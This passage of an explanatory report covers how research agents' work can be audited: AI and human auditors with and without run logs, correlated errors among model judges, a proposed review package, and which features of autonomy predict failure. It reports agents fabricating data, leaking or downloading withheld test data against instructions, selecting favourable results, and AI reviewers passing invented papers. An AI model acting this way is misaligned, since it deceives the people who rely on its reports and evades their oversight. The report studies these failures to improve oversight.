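Journals usually send a peer reviewer the manuscript and little else. Two trials at the *British Medical Journal* measured how many errors reviewers find this way. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper, and reviewers commented on two of them on average. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training had only small effects.

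Human reviewers in these trials caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Those errors, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, were visible in the text. Many of the failures of research agents can't be seen in the agent's paper, so a reviewer who reads only the paper may do worse.

### The same auditor with and without the records

Luo and colleagues tested how much the missing records matter. They had an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for one type of failure at a time, following rules written for that type. For each of four types, they assembled 100 projects that contained the failure and 100 that did not. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the logs and the code.

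| Failure | Correct verdicts, paper only | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Half of the projects were flawed, so an auditor could have been right about 50% of the time by tossing a coin or by calling every project sound. Over 800 verdicts, the accuracy of coin tosses would usually fall between 46.5% and 53.5%, a range that includes the auditor's 51.4%.

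When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Suppose the political scientist's institute ran this auditor on 200 analyses, 20 of which had the failure it was checking for.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed analyses flagged, out of 20 | 9 | 16 |
| Sound analyses flagged, out of 180 | 80 | 54 |
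| Share of flags that are correct | about 10% | about 23% |

One analysis in ten was flawed, so flags based on the paper alone are no better than picking analyses at random. With the logs and code, most flags are still false alarms, but the institute could have people read 70 traces instead of 200 and still reach 16 of the 20 flawed analyses.

In the later version of the study, Luo and colleagues added dataset fabrication as a fifth type of failure. The auditor was right in 53.7% of cases when it had only the paper and in 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. Because the mix of failures changed between versions, the rise from 74% in the earlier version to 81.5% is not evidence that auditing improved.

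Some of these failures were probably easier to find than real ones. The two systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted those failures, for instance by rewriting the code so that the training set included the test set. Selection after the fact occurred naturally, and the auditor did worst on it even with full records, missing a third of the cases. The auditor was also told which failure to look for each time. Luo and colleagues warn that it is not a general-purpose auditor and may miss kinds of misuse that no rule covers or that leave no trace in the logs.

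An AI reviewer can also accept a polished paper despite noticing a problem. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance. An institute that uses AI reviewers should therefore block any paper about which a reviewer raises a serious integrity concern, whatever its score.

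### Records that a reviewer can search

A newer model doesn't make up for a missing trace. *DiscoveryAgent* took 50 claims from one of its own reports, had a model falsify 25 of them, and asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. It repeated the test with five different selections of claims. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. A perfect score is 1.

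Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without a trace must have left most of the false claims unflagged. It was allowed to answer "uncertain", which counted as not finding the error. That is a reasonable answer from an auditor with no evidence, but it doesn't protect anyone who relies on the report.

How the agent organises its records matters too. The same auditor did worse with traces from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent, although both contained code, logs and results. In one Kosmos report, the researchers had changed a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to, not in the summary itself. *DiscoveryAgent* saves a separate record of each request its controlling agent makes, with the result, and labels each version of the code with the round and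 request that produced it. An auditor can therefore go from a claim to its evidence in a few steps.

The developers designed both the system and the test, so the test may have favoured their own format. The falsified claims also differed between systems, although adjusting for their difficulty did not remove the advantage. More fundamentally, the test covers only false reporting. If an agent had used a bad method and described it accurately, the correct verdict would have been "supported".

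### Ninefold and fourteenfold

The same team then tested people. They took an unfinished run of the protein-mutation project and had an AI write it up as an academic paper. A language model proposed 75 ways to misrepresent the work. The researchers dropped the easy ones, the duplicates and those nobody could plausibly find in the time available, which left 36 errors to plant.

Eight machine-learning researchers, split at random into two groups of four, reviewed the paper. Each had an hour and kept their own time.

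| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | Yes | Yes |
| Saved records of the run | No | Yes |
| AI assistance | None allowed; keyword search only | An audit agent that could read everything but change nothing |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

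*DiscoveryAgent* reports both a ninefold and a fourteenfold advantage for the audit group from these results. The ninefold figure compares the share of reported problems that matched a planted error (42.4% against 4.8%). The fourteenfold figure compares how many planted errors each person found (3.50 against 0.25), so it is closer to a catch rate. It is larger because the audit group also reported more problems.

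Both ratios depend on a single success in the code group. If that group had found one more planted error, the fourteenfold advantage would have become sevenfold. With four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could also account for much of the difference. The result is fairly convincing evidence of which group did better, but not of how much better it did.

Both groups caught few of the errors. Members of the audit group found an average of 3.5 of the 36, or just under 10%, and the code group found 0.7%. Even if no two members of the audit group had found the same error, the four would have found only 14 together. These rates aren't comparable with the quarter to a third in the *British Medical Journal* trials, because the researchers had removed the easy errors and reviewers had only an hour, which is less than two minutes per error. But an institute shouldn't assume that an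 audit agent will enable its reviewers to find most of the errors.

Some of the problems reviewers reported that matched no planted error may have been real, since an AI had written the paper and may have made errors of its own.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The audit group had the records and an AI to search them, while the code group had no records and could not use a chatbot or a coding agent, even on the code. Few machine-learning researchers would work without these tools today. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding agent would show how much of the advantage comes from the records. A fourth group with the records but no AI would show whether people can use a long trace unaided. The automated test is some evidence that the records matter, because only the trace varied in that test.

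The audit agents also found a problem that nobody had planted. The researchers had withheld the test data from the autonomous run and told the agent not to fetch it. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers returned to the last clean version, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. Without a record of the run's downloads, they might have published a score that meant very little.

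### When the reviewers are models too

If people can't read every trace, an institute may have several models review each one and trust the result when the models agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

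n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. If φ is 1, they are worth one. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391:

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding judges of the same kind would never give the panel the equivalent of more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the pairs they agreed on. The full panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

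Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes are even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies helped very little, with an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

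The effect on review is easiest to see with two auditors. Suppose each misses a share m of flawed analyses, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss the same flaw is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

In the first version of Luo and colleagues' test, the auditor given logs and code missed about 22% of flawed projects. Two such auditors would both miss a flaw 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 14% of the time if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56.

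Suppose one analysis in ten is flawed, each auditor wrongly flags 30% of sound analyses, and the same correlation applies to those false alarms.

| Result of the review | Chance that the analysis is flawed |
|---|---|
| No review yet | 10% |
| One auditor passes it | 3.4% |
| Two auditors with independent mistakes pass it | 1.1% |
| Two auditors with correlated mistakes pass it | 2.6% |

The second approval would cut the remaining risk by about two thirds if the auditors' mistakes were independent, but it cuts the risk by about a quarter when their mistakes are correlated.

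These figures are only illustrative, because neither study tested models on research review. Judging a pair of sentences is a much smaller task than searching a trace, and the correlation could be higher or lower when models search traces. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Both studies measured the mistakes that reviewers share with each other, but the mistakes a reviewer shares with the agent that did the work matter at least as much, since a model that would have made the same choice is less likely to flag it.

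Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, warn that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review. Their tool helps people decide which AI-written papers to read closely, but it still depends on an automated reviewer's scores and comments. In their collection of 103 papers, about three quarters of the scores fell between 5 and 6, so the scores alone did little to separate good papers from bad ones.

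An AI reviewer is more useful as a source of evidence than as a vote. If it reports that a number in the paper doesn't match the run, it can name the file and line so that a person can check. One participant in the *DiscoveryAgent* study checked the audit agent's report of a statistical inconsistency and pointed to a figure in the paper. The agent then withdrew the complaint because it had confused two different quantities. Rerunning the code is better still, because the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. But it won't reveal a poor choice of method, since the code will give the same answer every time.

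### What developers release

Reviewers outside the laboratory can examine only what someone has released. Ding and colleagues checked what had been released for 24 research systems, including a few that predate language models or work in chemistry and materials. Code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them.

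That is about 20 systems with code and 9 with seeds or traces, so at least 11 released code without either. An outside reviewer of those systems is in roughly the same position as the code group in the human study. The 38% may also overstate how many traces are available, because a system with seeds but no trace counts towards it. A seed can help someone repeat the reported run, but it doesn't reveal how many other runs there were.

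These rates are probably more reliable than the autonomy grades in the same survey, since the two coders agreed more often about released artefacts. But the survey covers only 24 systems, so each one changes a rate by about four percentage points. The rates also describe what developers published, not what a laboratory can keep. The political scientist, for example, can save the full trace of her own run even if the agent's developer has never released one.

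### A minimum review package

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper an AI scientist produces. These would provide the evidence, but the Kosmos example shows that auditors can overlook a fact in the files. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their agents produced results faster than they could review them, so what reviewers are given also has to save them time. The following list is one way to do that. Each item addresses a known failure of research agents.

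| Item | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and any approved plan, with dates | A replaced metric, a changed question, or a plan written after the results |
| The exact input data, with the number of rows kept at each step | Undisclosed subsets and invented data |
| The code, software versions and random seeds | Data leakage and coding errors |
| A list of every run in order, with its result, including discarded runs | Selection of the best or most welcome result |
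| A link from each number in the paper to the run that produced it | Numbers that no code produced, and real numbers from the wrong experiment |
| All warnings and departures from the plan | Warnings that the write-up left out |
| A record of the files and web pages the agent opened | Downloaded test data or answers |
| A register of every time someone started the agent on this question | Selection between runs |

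The software that runs the agent should produce these records wherever possible. If the agent writes its own list of runs, it can leave some out, by mistake or on purpose, and the reviewer would have no way to tell.

The order of reading matters when time is short. For the welfare study, the political scientist's reviewer could start with the list of runs, a table of a hundred rows. If 71 of the estimates are negative and the paper reports a positive one, the reviewer will see that within minutes and can ask why. The reviewer could then trace the paper's main numbers back to their runs and compare the row counts with the original survey. It would make sense to read code only after that, starting with the run that the paper reports. An audit agent could do the first pass over everything else, as long as it gives a file and line for each problem it raises.

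The package can show that the agent tried a hundred models, but to judge which of them a sensible analyst would have chosen, the reviewer would need a comparison set like the one Miao and colleagues built for about $100. The package also won't help much with a causal claim that the data can't support, so a reviewer should check the paper itself for such claims before spending hours on the logs.

The register is the hardest item to enforce. Software can record every run inside a project, but the political scientist could start the agent again from another account. An institute could make this harder by giving researchers access to agents through a single system that logs each start. A journal has no such system, so it would have to ask her to declare the other attempts and rely on her answer.

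## Which dimensions of autonomy predict failure

An institute that can't study every review package closely has to decide which delegations need the most attention. A single autonomy grade helps little, because it combines features that may affect failure in different ways. Six are worth separating: the length of the task, the agent's freedom to choose the question, data and method, the number of attempts it makes while it can see the final score, the strength of the external check, the familiarity of the data, and the number of agents working together. An external check is a test of the result that doesn't rely on the agent's own judgement, such as a proof checker or a measurement.

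Researchers can attribute a change in failures to one of these features if they change only that feature. When they compare tasks that already differ in that feature, another difference between the tasks may be responsible. For instance, long tasks often come with vaguer instructions than short ones.

### Unfinished work and flawed work

A feature may predict whether an agent will finish a task but be a poor predictor of whether the finished work is sound. Suppose one agent submits 46 of 100 tasks as finished and another submits 79. If a tenth of each agent's finished work is flawed, reviewers have about five hidden flawed results to find from the first agent and about eight from the second, even though the second fails to finish less often.

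Most benchmarks report a single success rate, which doesn't separate completing a task from using the right evidence to complete it. *EVIDENT* (2026) scored the two separately for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. The scores were closest when the agent only had to match the user's words to visible labels, and much further apart when it had to infer an unstated condition or interpret icons, colours and layout. Using a website is very different from doing research, but choosing a statistical model also depends on unstated conditions.

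Agents also submit work they have reason to doubt. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks, agents often submitted work without checking the properties that mattered most or fixing errors they had already noticed. Some submitted incomplete applications when they could have asked the user for the missing documents.

### Length of task

The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon, defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), they now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

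The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if METR's human task times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

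OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. The figures below are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished these tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports the figure for longer tasks.

| Work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours (October) | 46% |
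| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours (October) | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems (August to mid-October) | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models (August to mid-October) | 25% |

Doubling task length lowered success by 11 percentage points, while success rates for the two kinds of work differ by 54 points. That suggests the type of task matters more than its length, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the length bands are adjacent, while the two kinds of work may be among the extremes. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, so the gap between the two kinds of work may partly reflect length.

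METR's and OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile if length alone determines failure. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, its chance of success on a task of t hours would be

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

where h is its time horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, it would complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in that range. The models differed, and OpenAI estimated human effort where METR timed people. OpenAI also counted only work done without help. Still, the gap probably reflects the tasks too, because METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers and OpenAI's from everyday research.

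The same formula also overstates how much the success rate of OpenAI's agents falls on longer tasks. Starting from 46% at three hours, it predicts 21% at six hours, but the reported rate is 35%. Researchers may delegate a long task only when they think it suits an agent, which could explain the gap. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October can't be attributed to better agents alone.

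Task length may also be better measured in commands than in hours. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compared agents with people on command-line tasks and found that tasks needing many commands were consistently harder for agents, even when people finished them quickly. If an agent gets 1% of commands wrong and never recovers, it completes 82% of 20-command tasks but 37% of 100-command tasks. Waiting for a program to finish can add hours to a task without increasing this risk.

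*VADE* (2026), which describes a system for building test tasks from professional documents, comes closest to an experiment on length. Its developers lengthened six tasks, and the model that had built the tasks still got the main conclusion right in all 12 runs, though on one task its time rose from 188 to 297 seconds. *VADE* concludes that added material makes a task harder only when it changes something the answer depends on. Twelve runs by a model working on its own tasks are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that length matters mainly when it adds places where a mistake affects the result.

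All of this concerns whether agents succeed, but a success rate can hide flawed work. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out uncertain outcomes. These could easily include flawed results that look finished.

### Freedom to choose the question, data and method

Agents seem to do worse when they have to design the research themselves. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gave agents research questions from published machine-learning papers and tested whether they could rediscover the findings. The agents did better when the procedure was direct and well specified, and worse when they had to design an experiment in several steps or reason about controls. Most errors came from planning the research and drawing conclusions. The best agent, Claude Code, scored 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that compares its claims with the original findings.

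This comparison is between different tasks, and questions that require a complicated design may also be harder for other reasons. The same agents might have failed even if they had been given the design. The benchmark dates from February 2026, so current agents would probably score higher.

Two experiments described earlier varied agents' freedom directly, with different results. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the agent's own code with predetermined code, the share of economics papers with a critical failure fell by about 30 percentage points. But when Miao and colleagues specified the exact quantity their agents had to estimate, agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing results. Removing one choice may have little effect if the agent can still reach the answer it favours through other choices.

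The effect of freedom therefore depends on which choices the agent still has. If the political scientist fixes the measure of immigration but lets her agent decide which countries to drop, the agent can still steer the result. Zhu and colleagues didn't test freedom over data, method and question separately, so nobody knows which is the most dangerous. An experiment could give agents the same question and fix the data in one group, the method in another and both in a third.

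### Attempts combined with sight of the final score

Selection requires both multiple attempts and a visible score. An agent can't pick the analysis with the best test score if it runs only one or doesn't see the scores.

In an experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores but kept the runs the same. Both systems' evaluators changed their choices, which the quality of the runs can't explain. The experiment always offered five runs, so it didn't measure how the risk grows with the number of attempts. The earlier arithmetic on the best of 20 variants fills part of that gap. Going from 20 attempts to 100 raises the expected exaggeration by about a third, while doubling the noise in the scores doubles it. An institute should therefore worry about a handful of attempts on a small, noisy test as well as hundreds on a large one.

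An agent's results can vary greatly between attempts at the same task. On one FIRE-Bench task, Claude Code scored an average of 66.7 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures. In that case, a developer who reported only the best run would be reporting a valid finding, but would make an agent that failed one time in three look perfect.

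The evidence is less certain for exploratory research, where there may be no separate test score and results are judged by whether the estimate looks interesting. Gunsilius and colleagues found that when they asked agents for a compelling finding, the agents reported significant results far too often in data with no real effects. How often agents do this under ordinary instructions is still an open question.

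### The strength of the external check

Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking a result on eight levels. A check ranks higher when it depends less on anyone's opinion. The table shows the main levels, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof | The formal statement may differ from the intended claim |
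| Executable test | AlphaEvolve ranks the programs it evolves by running them on tests | The test may miss a fault or reject a correct answer |
| Physical measurement | A robotic laboratory analyses the compound it has made | Someone may misinterpret the measurement |
| Human judgement | An expert reads the paper | The expert may overlook the flaw |
| A model's opinion | A language model grades its own chemistry | The grader may share the mistake |

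Even a formally verified proof needs some human review. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that mathematicians reviewing the result still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the mathematical claim. Confirming this is much easier than checking every step of a 166-page report by hand.

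A test can also reject a valid answer. In one *VADE* banking task, the hidden scoring rejected an answer that a permitted source explicitly supported. Another reviewer had already reproduced the expected answer, but had only the evidence selected for the question and so couldn't see that a second answer was valid.

The weakest check, an agent's evaluation of its own work, may be nearly worthless. According to the paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed outcomes when it evaluated its own work. Research agents often have no stronger check. Ding and colleagues graded nine systems as feeding results back into their next step. Seven of these simply reran mechanically, and another claimed to do more but had no external check. Only CAMEO, which predates language-model agents, had outside validation inside the loop.

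A-Lab shows that the check on a physical experiment's results can be weak. The laboratory's robots made real samples, and it reported dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists then disputed its identification of the crystalline compounds in those samples, a step called phase identification. Laboratories usually do this by comparing the way a sample scatters X-rays with the patterns expected from known and predicted compounds. Related compounds can give similar patterns, so a laboratory can mistake a known material for a new one.

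King argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest": experiments may be noisy, but the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone. That was true of A-Lab's powders, but software or a person can still draw the wrong conclusion from the measurements.

The difference can be large even when the robots and experiments are identical. Suppose half of a laboratory's samples contain the intended compound, and the identification step accepts all of those. If it also accepts 2% of the others, about 2% of the reported discoveries will be false. If it accepts 40% of the others, about 29% will be false.

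It is harder to show that a strong check makes agents fail less. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the difference may narrow.

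But AI companies have trained models most heavily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and noted that developers had deliberately targeted these fields. Agents could do better in these fields because of the extra training rather than because they have access to a check. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without access to a strong check. None of the comparisons between fields does this.

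A strong check also exposes errors that would otherwise end up in a finished paper, even if it leaves the agent's error rate unchanged.

### Familiarity of the data

In HLER's main experiment, the version without human approval failed most often on the Qing-dynasty registers, probably the least familiar of the four datasets. The registers also differ from modern health surveys in what they record and which questions they can be used to answer, so unfamiliarity is only one possible cause.

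The largest body of evidence is similarly indirect. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) combined 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks and predicted each task's difficulty from its description. Some tasks turned out easier than predicted, which may have been because they were familiar to the agent or had a shortcut. Either would raise an agent's score without making it better at research.

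This makes familiarity hard to use as a warning sign. An agent working on unfamiliar data may make visible mistakes. If the dataset is famous, the agent may already know the published answer and write up an analysis that leads to it, producing a report that would look better but could be worse. Luo and colleagues invented their shape-and-colour task for this reason. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used questions from unpublished conference submissions, so agents could neither remember the answers nor find them online, and had the original authors grade the resulting papers. Both designs remove familiarity but don't measure its effect.

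Measuring the effect of familiarity should take fairly little work. The political scientist could give some agents her original survey and others a disguised copy, with different names for the countries and variables but the same numbers. If agents reported the conventional answer more often with the original, familiarity would be the likely cause. The disguise would also remove background knowledge that an analyst legitimately needs, so the questionnaire would have to stay clear.

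### The number of cooperating agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the best experiment on this dimension. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks, giving each the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinating agent divides the work and checks what comes back. In the other two kinds, agents can talk to each other, one with a coordinator and one without.

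The results for centralized teams on four of the benchmarks show how much the task matters. The last column follows from the success rates.

| Task | One agent succeeds | Centralized team succeeds | Team's failure rate ÷ single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 32% | 1.00 |
| Common office work | 62.9% | about 62% | 1.02 |
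| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 |

In financial analysis, agents could research filings and news at the same time. The Minecraft tasks required steps in a fixed order, but teams split them up anyway. In one case, an agent looked up a recipe that was available instantly and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did useful work. Independent teams did even worse on these tasks, succeeding 17% of the time.

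The most quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computing work arises when coordination breaks down, not how often teams fail. A single agent fails on 43% of the Minecraft tasks, so a team's failure rate on those tasks can be at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as high. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates instead, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3.

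The confusion has already spread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 and 4.4 in support of a theorem about the chance of failure. The theorem itself is useful. If n agents each do one part of a job, each makes an error with probability p, and one undetected error spoils the result, a team fails more often than a single agent by a factor of

A = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p ≤ n

If each of five agents has a 5% error rate, the team fails 22.6% of the time, or 4.5 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the team fails 6.1% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as one agent. The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is probably not true of agents based on the same model.

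Similar agents may also be poor at catching each other's mistakes. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no mistakes, while small models kept more independent views. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive explanations, which make other models more likely to defer.

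Kim and colleagues' experiment is a limited guide to supervising research. None of its six benchmarks is a research project, the models are from 2025, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per arrangement. Matching the budgets made the comparison fair but left each agent in a team with less computing than an agent working alone, whereas laboratories that add agents usually add computing as well. The experiment measured whether teams completed tasks, so its results don't establish whether teams produce more flawed papers. The Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents, and its reliability depended far more on the proof checker than on the number of agents.

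### Comparing the dimensions

The table rates the evidence that each feature affects failure. A strong rating doesn't mean that the feature has a large effect.

| Dimension | Kind of evidence | Strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Mostly comparisons between tasks; one very small experiment | Good for predicting unfinished work, weak on causes | The effect on flawed results |
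| Freedom to choose | Two experiments that each removed some choices; comparisons between tasks | Moderate | Which choices matter most |
| Attempts with sight of the final score | Experiment that changed the scores; arithmetic | Strong | How often it happens under ordinary instructions |
| External check | Comparisons between fields and systems | Weak on whether it prevents errors | The same task with and without a strong check |
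| Familiarity of the data | Comparisons between datasets and benchmarks | Weak | The same data in disguise |
| Number of agents | Experiment with equal computing budgets | Strong for completing tasks, weak for research | The effect on flawed papers |

No published study seems to compare all six dimensions in a single analysis of research agents. Kim and colleagues come closest, with a statistical model that combines the language model's ability, the task's features and the way the agents coordinate. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance, and it correctly predicted the best way to coordinate the agents for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

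But that model would be hard to use as a warning system. One of its predictors, coordination efficiency, is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, so it contains part of the result it is supposed to explain, and nobody could know it before a run. The model also leaves out the number of attempts and the strength of the external check.

Any ranking is therefore a judgement. For flawed work that looks finished, the most reasonable order puts attempts made while the agent can see the final score first, because the evidence is experimental and the selection among attempts usually isn't disclosed in the paper. The external check comes second because almost any other flaw can go unnoticed without one, though the causal evidence is weak. Freedom comes third because it gives an agent more ways to reach a welcome answer, but the two experiments disagree about how much removing some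 of them helps.

The number of agents ranks fourth because adding agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and familiarity ranks fifth because there is so little evidence about it. Length ranks last, although it is a good predictor of whether an agent will finish, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid wasted computing might rank it first. The political scientist's agent finishes in 15 minutes, but its main risk is that it chose one estimate from a hundred with nothing outside the survey to test it against.

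Researchers could replace this judgement with a measurement. Setting each of the six dimensions to high or low gives 64 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 1,280 runs. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, the agents would cost about $2,150, though teams and longer tasks would cost more. Nobody has run this experiment, possibly because having three experts spend an hour on each result would take 3,840 hours.

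## Setting review requirements for research agents

Organisations that use research agents have to set review requirements without waiting for that experiment. The best-documented examples of current practice come from mathematics, where a proof checker does most of the reviewing.

### Two proofs too long for anyone to read

In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed it. Anthropic describes his mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

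According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Before agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. This caught several false statements but wasn't fully reliable. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating that case.

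The agents' platform compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements that proof relied on, so a "proved" label on the final theorem didn't show that the pieces fitted together. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. It also ran two outside tools, one that confirmed the agents had proved exactly the intended statement and another, an independent version of Lean's core, that accepted every step. No one has refereed the 13 million lines as mathematics, but these checks are strong enough to know that the theorem holds without reading them.

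*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without anyone steering them. But the team had provided much of the direction before the run by giving the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

The company Axiom Math used more people on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors and publish the 108-milestone blueprint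 they gave the agents. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the milestones broke down into about 380 smaller tasks.

### What companies say about work that is harder to check

In both projects, people could concentrate on the goal and the plan because Lean checked the steps. AI companies have published much less about how people should review research that no program can check.

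*Human-Guided Agentic Research* quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will hold back AI development if people can't review code as fast as its models write it, and predicts the same problem in research. It distinguishes work with a defined end point, such as a proof, from exploratory work, where nothing signals that the agent has gone off course and one unnoticed error can invalidate all the work that builds on it.

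Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues more broadly that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. In responses to a US government consultation in March 2026, Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, while Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a weakness. These statements explain why people can't approve everything, but they don't specify what share of a research institute's results someone should read.

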